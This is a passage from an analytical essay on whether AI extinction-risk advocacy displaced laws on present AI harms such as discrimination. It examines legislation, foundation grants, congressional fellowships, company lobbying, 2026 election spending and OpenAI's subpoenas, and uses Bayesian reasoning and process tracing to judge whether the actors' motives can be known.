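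ARI was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, complained that preemption would never expire and would start immediately, although the new market for auditors would take years to develop. He also defended laws outside ARI's safety agenda, warning that poor drafting could extend preemption to those that protect patients and consumers from AI.

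The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill as the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It had objected that the draft's preemption clause would stop states from passing even mild transparency rules.

A week before the bill appeared, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote to House Democrats that any comprehensive AI law should start from civil rights. It wanted compulsory bias testing, stronger privacy protections and no preemption at all. It also wanted Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, which would let people challenge a practice that disadvantages a racial or other protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The FRONTIER Act, which deals with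 catastrophic risk, doesn't provide any of this.

In a weaker form of displacement, a legislator who has voted for the FRONTIER Act can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI, and may feel less pressure to pass a civil rights bill next. But one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "only the first step" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Safety groups didn't trade away the Leadership Conference's demands, but most of the ones Trahan quoted supported the bill without making those demands a condition.

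The bargain could still get worse for civil rights. Obernolte said in September that the House might combine the FRONTIER Act with 11 related bills for a single vote, and a larger package gives negotiators more to trade. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That strengthens those who want to keep state laws, but it still leaves Democrats four votes short of ending a filibuster, and the president, who has tried to override those laws, can veto a bill that protects them.

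*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 1 December, Fiefia proposed leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress, and matters such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Matt Schruers, who speaks for technology companies, said the real goal was a consistent national approach. Only Schruers's goal would require Congress to override state laws on present harms, and only if Congress chose a standard weaker than those laws.

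### The cases compared

| Case | Effect on protection against present harms | Who wanted the change | Part played by safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021–2024 | Mixed: new bans and rights, but companies can exempt some systems | Industry wanted the exemption | Campaigned for rules on general-purpose models, as ethics researchers did |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Weaker: discrimination became optional | Watchdogs blame large companies | Helped write the code |
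| EU Omnibus, 2026 | Weaker: high-risk duties postponed | European companies, Draghi, the Commission | Possibly indirect, through the effort spent on the code |
| British institute, 2025 | Less research on bias, no change in law | Ministers | Their campaign led to the institute |
| British data law, 2025 | Weaker | Conservative MPs, then governments of both parties | None apparent; the plan dates from 2021 |
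| Colorado, 2026 | Weaker | The governor, xAI, the Justice Department | No trade; Musk had signed the pause letter |
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | None, because it failed | Republican leaders and industry | Opposed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | Pressure on states | The Trump administration | The administration also fought a state safety bill |
| California, 2025–2026 | A veto, then a new law on firing | Business groups opposed the first bill | No known trade |
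| June draft | Would have suspended some laws | Sponsors who wanted a national standard | Criticised the preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Probably small | The same sponsors | Mostly praised it, with reservations |

This pattern weakens the claim that safety groups bargained away other people's protections. Where protections were weakened, companies or governments had usually asked for the change, citing growth, and several of their plans predate the alarm about extinction. The European code and the British institute give the critics the most support. In both cases, officials had promised to look at bias and catastrophe together, but dropped bias when they narrowed the work.

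But a list of who asked for what can't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT made legislators eager to act on AI in 2023, and without the warnings they might have passed a federal law on discrimination, or they might have passed nothing, as in the previous four years. Nor do we know how the European negotiations would have gone if Bengio and his colleagues had worked on standards for hiring software.

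Comparing states is a partial substitute, because they have made different choices. If safety laws displace protections against present harms, states that pass a frontier law should pass fewer laws on discrimination, surveillance and work than similar states that don't. The first few examples point the other way. California and Illinois have both kinds of law. Colorado weakened its discrimination law, and it isn't among the three states whose frontier laws the FRONTIER Act targets. Three states are far too few to settle the question, and a state whose legislators favor regulation will tend to pass both kinds of law. A researcher would need to compare each state with its own earlier record, and count the bills that died in committee as well as those that passed.

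## What funding, staffing and lobbying records show

People on every side of this dispute cite records of grants, salaries, lobbying and campaign donations. They draw three conclusions from them. The mildest is that a donor shares a group's aims. A stronger one is that the donor directs the group's work. The most serious is that the funding serves a hidden aim, such as protecting an investment in an AI company.

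Suppose a foundation gives a think tank $5 million to study dangerous AI. The grant is good evidence that the foundation wants the subject studied. A critic who wanted to show that the foundation directs the research would need a contract that lets the foundation approve reports, or emails in which it asks for changes. A concealed aim would be even harder to show, because the critic would need a record of the donors privately admitting to an aim they publicly deny.

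### Grants

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). The table shows some of the grants to policy groups that Politico reported.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose or main work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million, in 2019 and 2021 | Research on technology and national security |
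| RAND, a think tank | $15.5 million, in 2023 | $5.5 million for risks from advanced AI, $10 million for biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, in 2022 | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Horizon fellowships | Nearly $3 million, in 2022 | Salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks |

These grants total about $121 million, four-fifths of which went to CSET. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, but CSET said it chose its own projects and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Counting the whole sum as money for warnings about extinction would therefore exaggerate that funding. The table leaves out scientific research, on which the foundation planned to spend about $40 million in five months of 2025.

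Individual ethics groups usually receive much less. The Algorithmic Justice League's 2023 grant from the Ford Foundation, for example, was $1.33 million over three years. But the foundations behind such groups are rich. In November 2023 ten of them pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 another coalition of ten, Humanity AI, pledged $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, about four times the yearly average of the grants in the table. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network led the coalition, and Ford and Mozilla joined.

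A pledge isn't a grant, though, and Humanity AI also covers education and culture, so only part of its money will reach groups that press for laws on discrimination or surveillance. Some members may also be counting grants they would have made anyway. Even so, the pledges are evidence that alarm about extinction did not lead large foundations to neglect present harms. They are weaker evidence about who had more influence in 2023, when safety donors had already been funding work in Washington for four years.

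### Fellows in Congress

Politico focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. American law has allowed nonprofits to fund fellows in government since 1970. In 2023, the three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

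Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Politico pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties with OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it didn't test applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

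A Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates these replies. According to Politico, it said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Another of the foundation's pages said fellows would help draft legislation. This is strong evidence of shared aims and access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the foundation told fellows what to write, and Politico didn't report any such instruction.

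The offices' proposals are a better test of the displacement claim than who paid the staff. The framework that Blumenthal published with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 included the licences that safety advocates wanted, but it also covered facial recognition and would have let people sue when an AI system violated their civil rights. Neither part became law. Whatever Blumenthal's fellow contributed, the office kept present harms in its plans.

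The fellowships may have a longer effect than one bill. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service. A donor who pays a fellow's salary for a year may therefore influence who advises the government for decades. Zwetsloot said he would prefer offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. If Congress paid for those experts, the objection to private money would no longer apply.

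### RAND and the executive order

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, connects many of the organisations that critics name. He was CSET's founding director, then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend both of its 2023 grants to RAND.

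In April 2023, the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed several people a plan for AI licensing. He said he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients of the email to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the plan wasn't final. It also said its rules prevented funders from influencing its work.

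The request for secrecy justifies some suspicion, since Alstott was seeking support for a law and didn't want the public to know where the plan came from. But he and Matheny also argued openly for the same aim. Both testified to Congress about extreme risks from AI that year, and Matheny recommended licensing in *The Washington Post*.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. RAND confirmed that its staff had advised the White House. The order required developers to share safety test results with the government, which was close to what RAND researchers had recommended.

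This is the clearest case of a group with safety funding influencing federal policy. The funding may not explain the influence, though, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so officials already knew them and their views. The order also told agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, so RAND's advice didn't keep discrimination out of it. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

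Critics also suspected that the network was working for the companies. Deborah Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies, but advocates who campaigned for licensing couldn't have been following instructions from both.

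### What companies asked for

When Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in May 2023, OpenAI had already lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act. Perrigo obtained the paper and described it in *Time* in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also objected to a proposal to treat AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work.

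That proposal addressed deception, a present harm, and the European Parliament left it out of the version it adopted in June 2023. This supports the critics' claim that OpenAI wanted weaker rules on its existing products. But OpenAI sent the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the statement on extinction. The argument Perrigo described was also about current products. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

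American state bills allow a better comparison because several companies took positions on the same text. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

| Company | Bill | Position | Changes or alternative sought |
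|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Federal rules |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | Less liability for developers of open models |
| Google | SB 1047 | Opposed | Federal rules |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Fewer penalties before any harm occurred; no new state agency |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Says it did not oppose | Companies that follow European or federal arrangements should count as complying |
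| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | Preferred a federal law |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act | Supported when signed | A federal law as well |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Had early doubts, then supported it when signed | Narrower scope; concern for smaller companies |

Most of these positions don't fit Sacks's version of the capture claim, that companies want rules that burden their rivals. Three of the four companies opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the bills. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits better, but the bill's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, not to start-ups. Anthropic and its largest rivals already published the kind of plans that SB 53 requires, and the law stops them from abandoning the practice to save time. Endorsing the bill required little of Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence of either sacrifice or capture.

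Gebru's version, in which companies talk about danger while trying to avoid binding law, has more support. Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047's enforcement before giving the bill even cautious approval. OpenAI's request on SB 53 would have let companies replace duties under state law with another commitment, including an agreement with a federal agency. The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described this as "comments for harmonization with other standards". Duplicate paperwork is a real burden, but an agreement that a company negotiates for itself may be weaker than a law.

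Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country, arguing that such rules would slow innovation and help China. That argument is about competition and doesn't depend on fear of extinction.

Companies have fought laws on present harms just as directly. In 2025 OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a California bill to keep children away from chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Newsom vetoed the bill and the state adopted a weaker one. The companies helped weaken protection against a present harm, as critics fear, but they did so by opposing the bill openly rather than by diverting attention from the harm.

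Fathom, a nonprofit, was the main promoter of SB 813, another California proposal. The original bill would have given developers certified by a private standards body a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have been most useful to companies that expected to be sued, so the bill would be better evidence of capture if a frontier developer had written it.

### Election money

Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, must publicly name their donors, but nonprofits registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code don't have to if politics isn't their main activity. A donor who wants to stay anonymous can therefore give to a nonprofit, which can pass money to a super PAC, and the super PAC will name only the nonprofit.

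The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future had $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. The PAC wants a single national approach to AI regulation. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the PAC's network has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run issue ads without disclosing donors.

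Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, and many newspapers assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this in federal races. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

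By keeping quiet about the restriction, Anthropic and Public First Action hid how little of the donation could be used in elections. According to Transformer, the confusion probably helped, because politicians could believe that a wealthy company would defend them if they supported regulation. The restriction is also one of the few documented cases of a donor controlling what a group does, although Anthropic used its control to rule out a kind of spending.

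By the summer or autumn of 2026, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC.

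The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. The last row comes from Hashim (2026), *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*.

| Group | Main known donors | Spent on the midterms | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; the Brockmans | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
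| Public First | Anthropic, for non-election work; Amodei | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |
| Innovation Council Action | None disclosed | No record of any spending | None |

Public First's $63 million is more than the $40 million its nonprofit had raised from donors other than Anthropic. Its super PACs may have had further donors, or the total may include issue advertisements that Anthropic's rule allows. One such advertisement praised a New Jersey congressman and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards, but didn't ask them to vote for him. These figures don't show who paid for what.

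#### Who won

Leading the Future backed more winners partly because it chose many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal election records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Most went to primaries, especially the New York Democratic primary that Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The better-funded side lost, so the result doesn't show that money decides elections, but the spending against Bores may make other politicians warier of writing AI laws.

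That race also shows the sharpest contrast between OpenAI's words and its leaders' conduct. OpenAI had supported the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, but a committee funded by its president, Greg Brockman, later helped end the campaign of the bill's author. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though the Los Angeles Times mentions reports that OpenAI's policy chief helped conceive the group. Brockman was giving his own money, and he dropped a plan to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The donations are good evidence of what Brockman wants, but they don't establish that OpenAI runs the group.

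Neither network reliably controlled the politicians it helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In South Carolina, committees linked to the group spent more than $4 million on Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats her defeat as part of a wider rejection of candidates close to the AI industry.

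Of the politicians Public First chose to help, Manny Rutinel is the most relevant to the displacement claim. Rutinel, now a congressman-elect, was an architect of Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI. The network also planned advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety. A group trying to push present harms off the agenda would have little reason to help either of them. However, Public First could have chosen them because voters care more about children and jobs than about extinction.

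Both networks' advertising makes it hard for viewers to learn that the sponsor's real interest is AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to talk about the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Public First's committees have names such as Jobs and Democracy. Anyone who looks up either group can find its policy goals, so the advertisements hide the groups' interest in AI rather than a second agenda.

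#### The missing $100 million

Innovation Council Action said in March 2026 that it would spend more than $100 million to help candidates who supported Trump's AI policy. Hashim found that the money never appeared, and the group's super PAC closed without raising or spending anything. A Utah filing lists two executives of Craft Ventures, David Sacks's investment firm, among the group's three directors. Craft replied that it was not a donor and was not involved, and that its employees could join boards in a personal capacity.

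Directors have legal authority over an organisation, so the filing is better evidence of control than a donation would be. The filing ties the group to two of Sacks's colleagues, though not to Sacks himself. The group has also repeated his warnings about regulatory capture, which fits Johnston's finding that accounts with ties to the industry spread much of the September backlash. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found pages, since taken offline, in which the group called worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use "hoaxes". The group thus dismissed concerns about present harms as well as extinction.

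### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that rivals were secretly funding groups that criticised it, and in 2025 it looked for evidence through Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. One was the San Francisco Foundation, a general charity, so OpenAI's targets weren't only safety groups.

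Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked the group for any documents about Musk's role in Encode's founding and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reports that Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, answered that no such documents existed. Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53.

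Johnston told The Decoder that his Midas Project had received a nearly identical subpoena. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston, the group's only employee, heard on 19 August that a man was at his door with legal papers. OpenAI wanted his communications with journalists, members of Congress and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He later said that news of the case had led insurers to refuse to cover his organisation.

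Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, defended the search for the groups' donors by saying the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder. It is fair to ask this of organisations that lobby, but many American nonprofits don't have to answer. Kwon said delivering subpoenas through a sheriff was standard practice.

But OpenAI didn't need a list of every lawmaker Johnston had spoken to in order to find out whether Musk paid him. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. Still, the cost of answering could deter an organisation with one employee, whatever the company intended.

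Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI won the Musk case in 2026. Nothing OpenAI has made public from its subpoenas shows that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project. Encode's answer to its subpoena is stronger evidence than a press statement, because a false reply can bring penalties. But the answer covers only Musk and Zuckerberg, so it doesn't show who else funds the group. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding Encode because both wanted to stop its conversion.

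## Why motives are hard to test and what evidence could decide

Critics of AI companies often infer motives from interests, much as OpenAI did with Musk and Encode. They argue that if talk of extinction helps a company avoid a law, the company probably talks about extinction for that reason. Neither inference is strong, because people with very different motives often do the same thing.

### What conduct can hide

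An executive who fears that AI will escape human control would act much like one who thinks that's nonsense but finds the fear useful. Both would warn the public, offer to advise legislators and prefer rules their own companies could accept. Both would also want a great deal of money, because someone who hopes to build safe AI before a careless rival gets there needs investors as much as someone who hopes to get rich. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, reports that Musk and Altman agreed at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that building AI would take enormous sums.

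Many people also have several motives at once. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of trial exhibits, includes emails from when Musk and Altman were planning OpenAI. In November 2015 Musk offered the project as much of his time as would be useful, and wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". In December he wrote that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. He could have feared AI and still chosen the announcement's wording to impress recruits.

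The following month Demis Hassabis complained to Musk that OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-source AI was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied to his colleagues that the lab should share less as it got closer to powerful AI, but that for now sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Hassabis may have been sincere, but his warning also suited his own company, DeepMind, whose new rival was promising to give its work away.

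A whole company's motive is even harder to identify. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who had founded OpenAI with Altman almost two years earlier, wrote to him that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, because his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Outsiders who have only his speeches are unlikely to understand his motives better, and "OpenAI's motive" would have to include Brockman's and Sutskever's reasons too. An accusation is much easier to check if it names a person and a decision, for example that a certain executive raised extinction at a hearing to distract senators from a hiring bill.

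Effects are also a poor guide to intentions, as in the story of the bootleggers and Baptists. People sometimes foresee a bad effect, regret it and go ahead anyway. A campaigner might know that her frontier safety bill would use up the committee time set aside for a discrimination bill. She would then bear some responsibility for the loss, even if she had wanted both bills to pass.

Proof of a bad motive also wouldn't change how dangerous AI is. To reject a claim because of its source is to commit the genetic fallacy. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but houses do burn down. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the public can still be wrong. Motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, and much less once outsiders have tested the claim.

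Some accusations, such as Gebru's about the companies' stock market listings, would fit any outcome. More commonly, critics explain a company's support for a safety bill as regulatory capture and its opposition as an attempt to escape accountability. Either may be right in a particular case, but a critic who picks one only after learning the company's position has made no prediction that could fail. Defenders make the same mistake when they treat support as a sign of conscience and opposition as a principled objection to bad drafting.

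### An example with invented numbers

According to Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI companies deliberately use talk of extinction to divert regulation, and the other 800 are sincere. These numbers are invented. Before anyone looks at its conduct, a company picked at random has a 20% chance of being one of the 200.

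Now suppose that 90% of diverters and 80% of sincere companies issue public warnings. Then 180 diverters and 640 sincere companies issue them, so a company that warns has a 180 in 820 chance, or 22%, of being a diverter. The warning hardly changes the estimate, because most companies of both kinds issue one.

Next, a legislature proposes a strict safety bill. Suppose 80% of diverters oppose it to avoid rules, and 40% of sincere companies oppose it because of its cost or drafting. Among the companies that warned, 144 diverters and 256 sincere companies oppose the bill, so a company that did both has a 36% chance of being a diverter.

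The capture claim needs a separate calculation, which replaces the 200 diverters with 200 companies that want strict rules to hurt their rivals. If these companies issue warnings as often as the diverters did, but only 20% of them would oppose the strict bill, 36 would do both, alongside the 256 sincere companies. The chance of capture then falls to 12%.

| Companies that remain | Sincere | Diverters | Chance of diversion | Capture seekers | Chance of capture |
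|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Those that issue a warning | 640 | 180 | 22% | 180 | 22% |
| Those that also oppose the bill | 256 | 144 | 36% | 36 | 12% |

Opposing the bill is evidence that a company wants to divert regulation, but it is also evidence against the company seeking capture. If a company that had issued a warning supported the bill instead, the probability that it was a diverter would fall from 22% to 9%, and the probability that it was seeking capture would rise to 27%. A critic therefore can't count both support and opposition as evidence for the same accusation.

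The least certain number is the 40% of sincere companies assumed to oppose a strict bill. Much of the disagreement about what lobbying shows is about how a sincere company would behave. Most companies dislike audits and penalties whatever their leaders believe, and three of the four large developers that took a position on California's SB 1047 opposed it. If 70% of sincere companies would oppose a strict bill, a company's opposition raises the chance that it is trying to divert regulation only to 24%.

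The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. With the original numbers, a critic who began at 50% would end at 69%, and a defender who began at 5% would end at 11%. They would still disagree, even though both had responded correctly to the evidence. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is almost impossible will probably start with a high estimate.

Repeated warnings add less evidence than they appear to. A dozen independent warnings would raise the 20% to just over half, but an executive's twelfth speech isn't independent of the first, because people tend to repeat speeches that were successful.

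The example also treats diversion and sincerity as opposites, but an executive could believe in the danger and still use it to keep a hiring bill off the agenda.

### Hoops, smoking guns and straws

Political scientists often want to explain a single decision, so they can't rely on comparing large numbers of cases. In a method called process tracing, they look for evidence about each step that led to the decision and assess how much each piece can prove. They use several tests that draw informally on Bayesian logic (Bennett, *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, Spring 2014).

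An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay in consideration. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the night of the murder, but being there doesn't show guilt, because thousands of other people were there too. A smoking gun is strong proof, such as finding the suspect beside the body with the weapon, but its absence means little because most murderers aren't caught that way. A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

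The table applies these tests to the claim that a company uses talk of extinction to divert regulation, starting from a 20% probability for each test. These probabilities are invented too.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if diverting | Probability if sincere | Chance of diversion if found | Chance if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company warned of extinction in the week of a hearing on hiring software | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
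| Hoop | A law on present harms would have cost the company money | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | A memo proposed the warning as a way to stop that law | 10% | 0.1% | 96% | 18% |

The last column assumes that somebody has properly searched the company's files. If nobody has, the lack of a memo is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

Much of the evidence in this dispute provides either a hoop test, which can rule out a claim but not confirm it, or a straw in the wind, which only weakly supports a claim. The claim that executives invented the fear of extinction to sell their products fails a hoop test, because Altman and Amodei voiced that fear before they had those products to sell. The claim that they now exploit an old fear easily passes the same test. A donor needs some hold over a group to direct its research, so a grant lets that accusation pass a hoop test. It doesn't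 confirm the accusation, because many donors don't direct anything. The burst of attacks on AI safety after Jacob Coxon resigned is a straw in the wind for the claim that the attacks were coordinated.

The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on the exact claim being tested. OpenAI's 2022 paper to European officials is nearly conclusive evidence that the company wanted lighter rules for its own products, but at best weak evidence that it used fear of extinction to get them.

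Investigators also need to know what a company usually says about extinction. They would learn little from a warning in the week of the hearing if the company issued one every month. A company that had never mentioned the subject before would deserve a closer look.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of motive than speeches, but only if an insincere person would have been unwilling to make the same sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. Employers can use a degree to identify able applicants, even if the course taught those applicants nothing, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get.

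Suppose delaying a new model would cost a company $300 million. A company that fears the model thinks the delay is worth $500 million in avoided risk, while a company that doesn't fear it would gain only $100 million in good publicity. Only the first company would delay, so a delay would show that the fear is real. But if the publicity were worth $400 million, both companies would delay, and an observer would learn nothing about their motives, even though the delay would still cost $300 million.

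If investors and customers reliably reward caution, Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is weak evidence of its motives, because a company with no safety concerns would have made the same decision. A sacrifice meant to stay private would be more convincing. So is one made by people with little to gain from the attention, such as the employees who resigned before their shares vested.

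Giving something up is evidence only about how much a person wanted that thing. In August 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that he was considering taking no equity in OpenAI's planned profit-making arm, because he liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if the company failed to build AGI but was going to build something else of value. In October 2022, when investors were valuing OpenAI at $20 billion, he told Musk that he still had no equity. That is fairly good evidence that he wasn't in it mainly for the money. But Sutskever and Brockman had been worried by his wish to be chief executive, and a person who wants influence may not mind giving up shares to get it.

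Musk's donations are just as hard to interpret. He gave OpenAI about $31 million in 2016 and 2017, which suggests that he cared about the project. In September 2017 he insisted that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, and by then he had withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Someone might want that control because they feared what others would do with AI or simply because they liked being in charge.

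### The same accusation against AI ethics

A few years before critics accused companies of using warnings about extinction to avoid regulation, other critics accused them of using ethics the same way. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology firms of "ethics washing". He thought they were paying for academic debate to create an illusion of action and delay real laws.

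Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a more detailed case that December in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that required technical adjustments, but wanted to avoid laws that restricted or banned a product, and that talk of "fairness" and "bias" helped them by making a harmful product look repairable. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a milder law that included tests for bias.

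Ochigame also had inside evidence, because the Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body founded by Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. In late 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of software to help decide which defendants should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed any use of such software. One of them complained in an email that the draft presented the problem as a technical one that better data could solve.

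Joichi Ito, who ran the lab, agreed in private, telling a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 he and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort.

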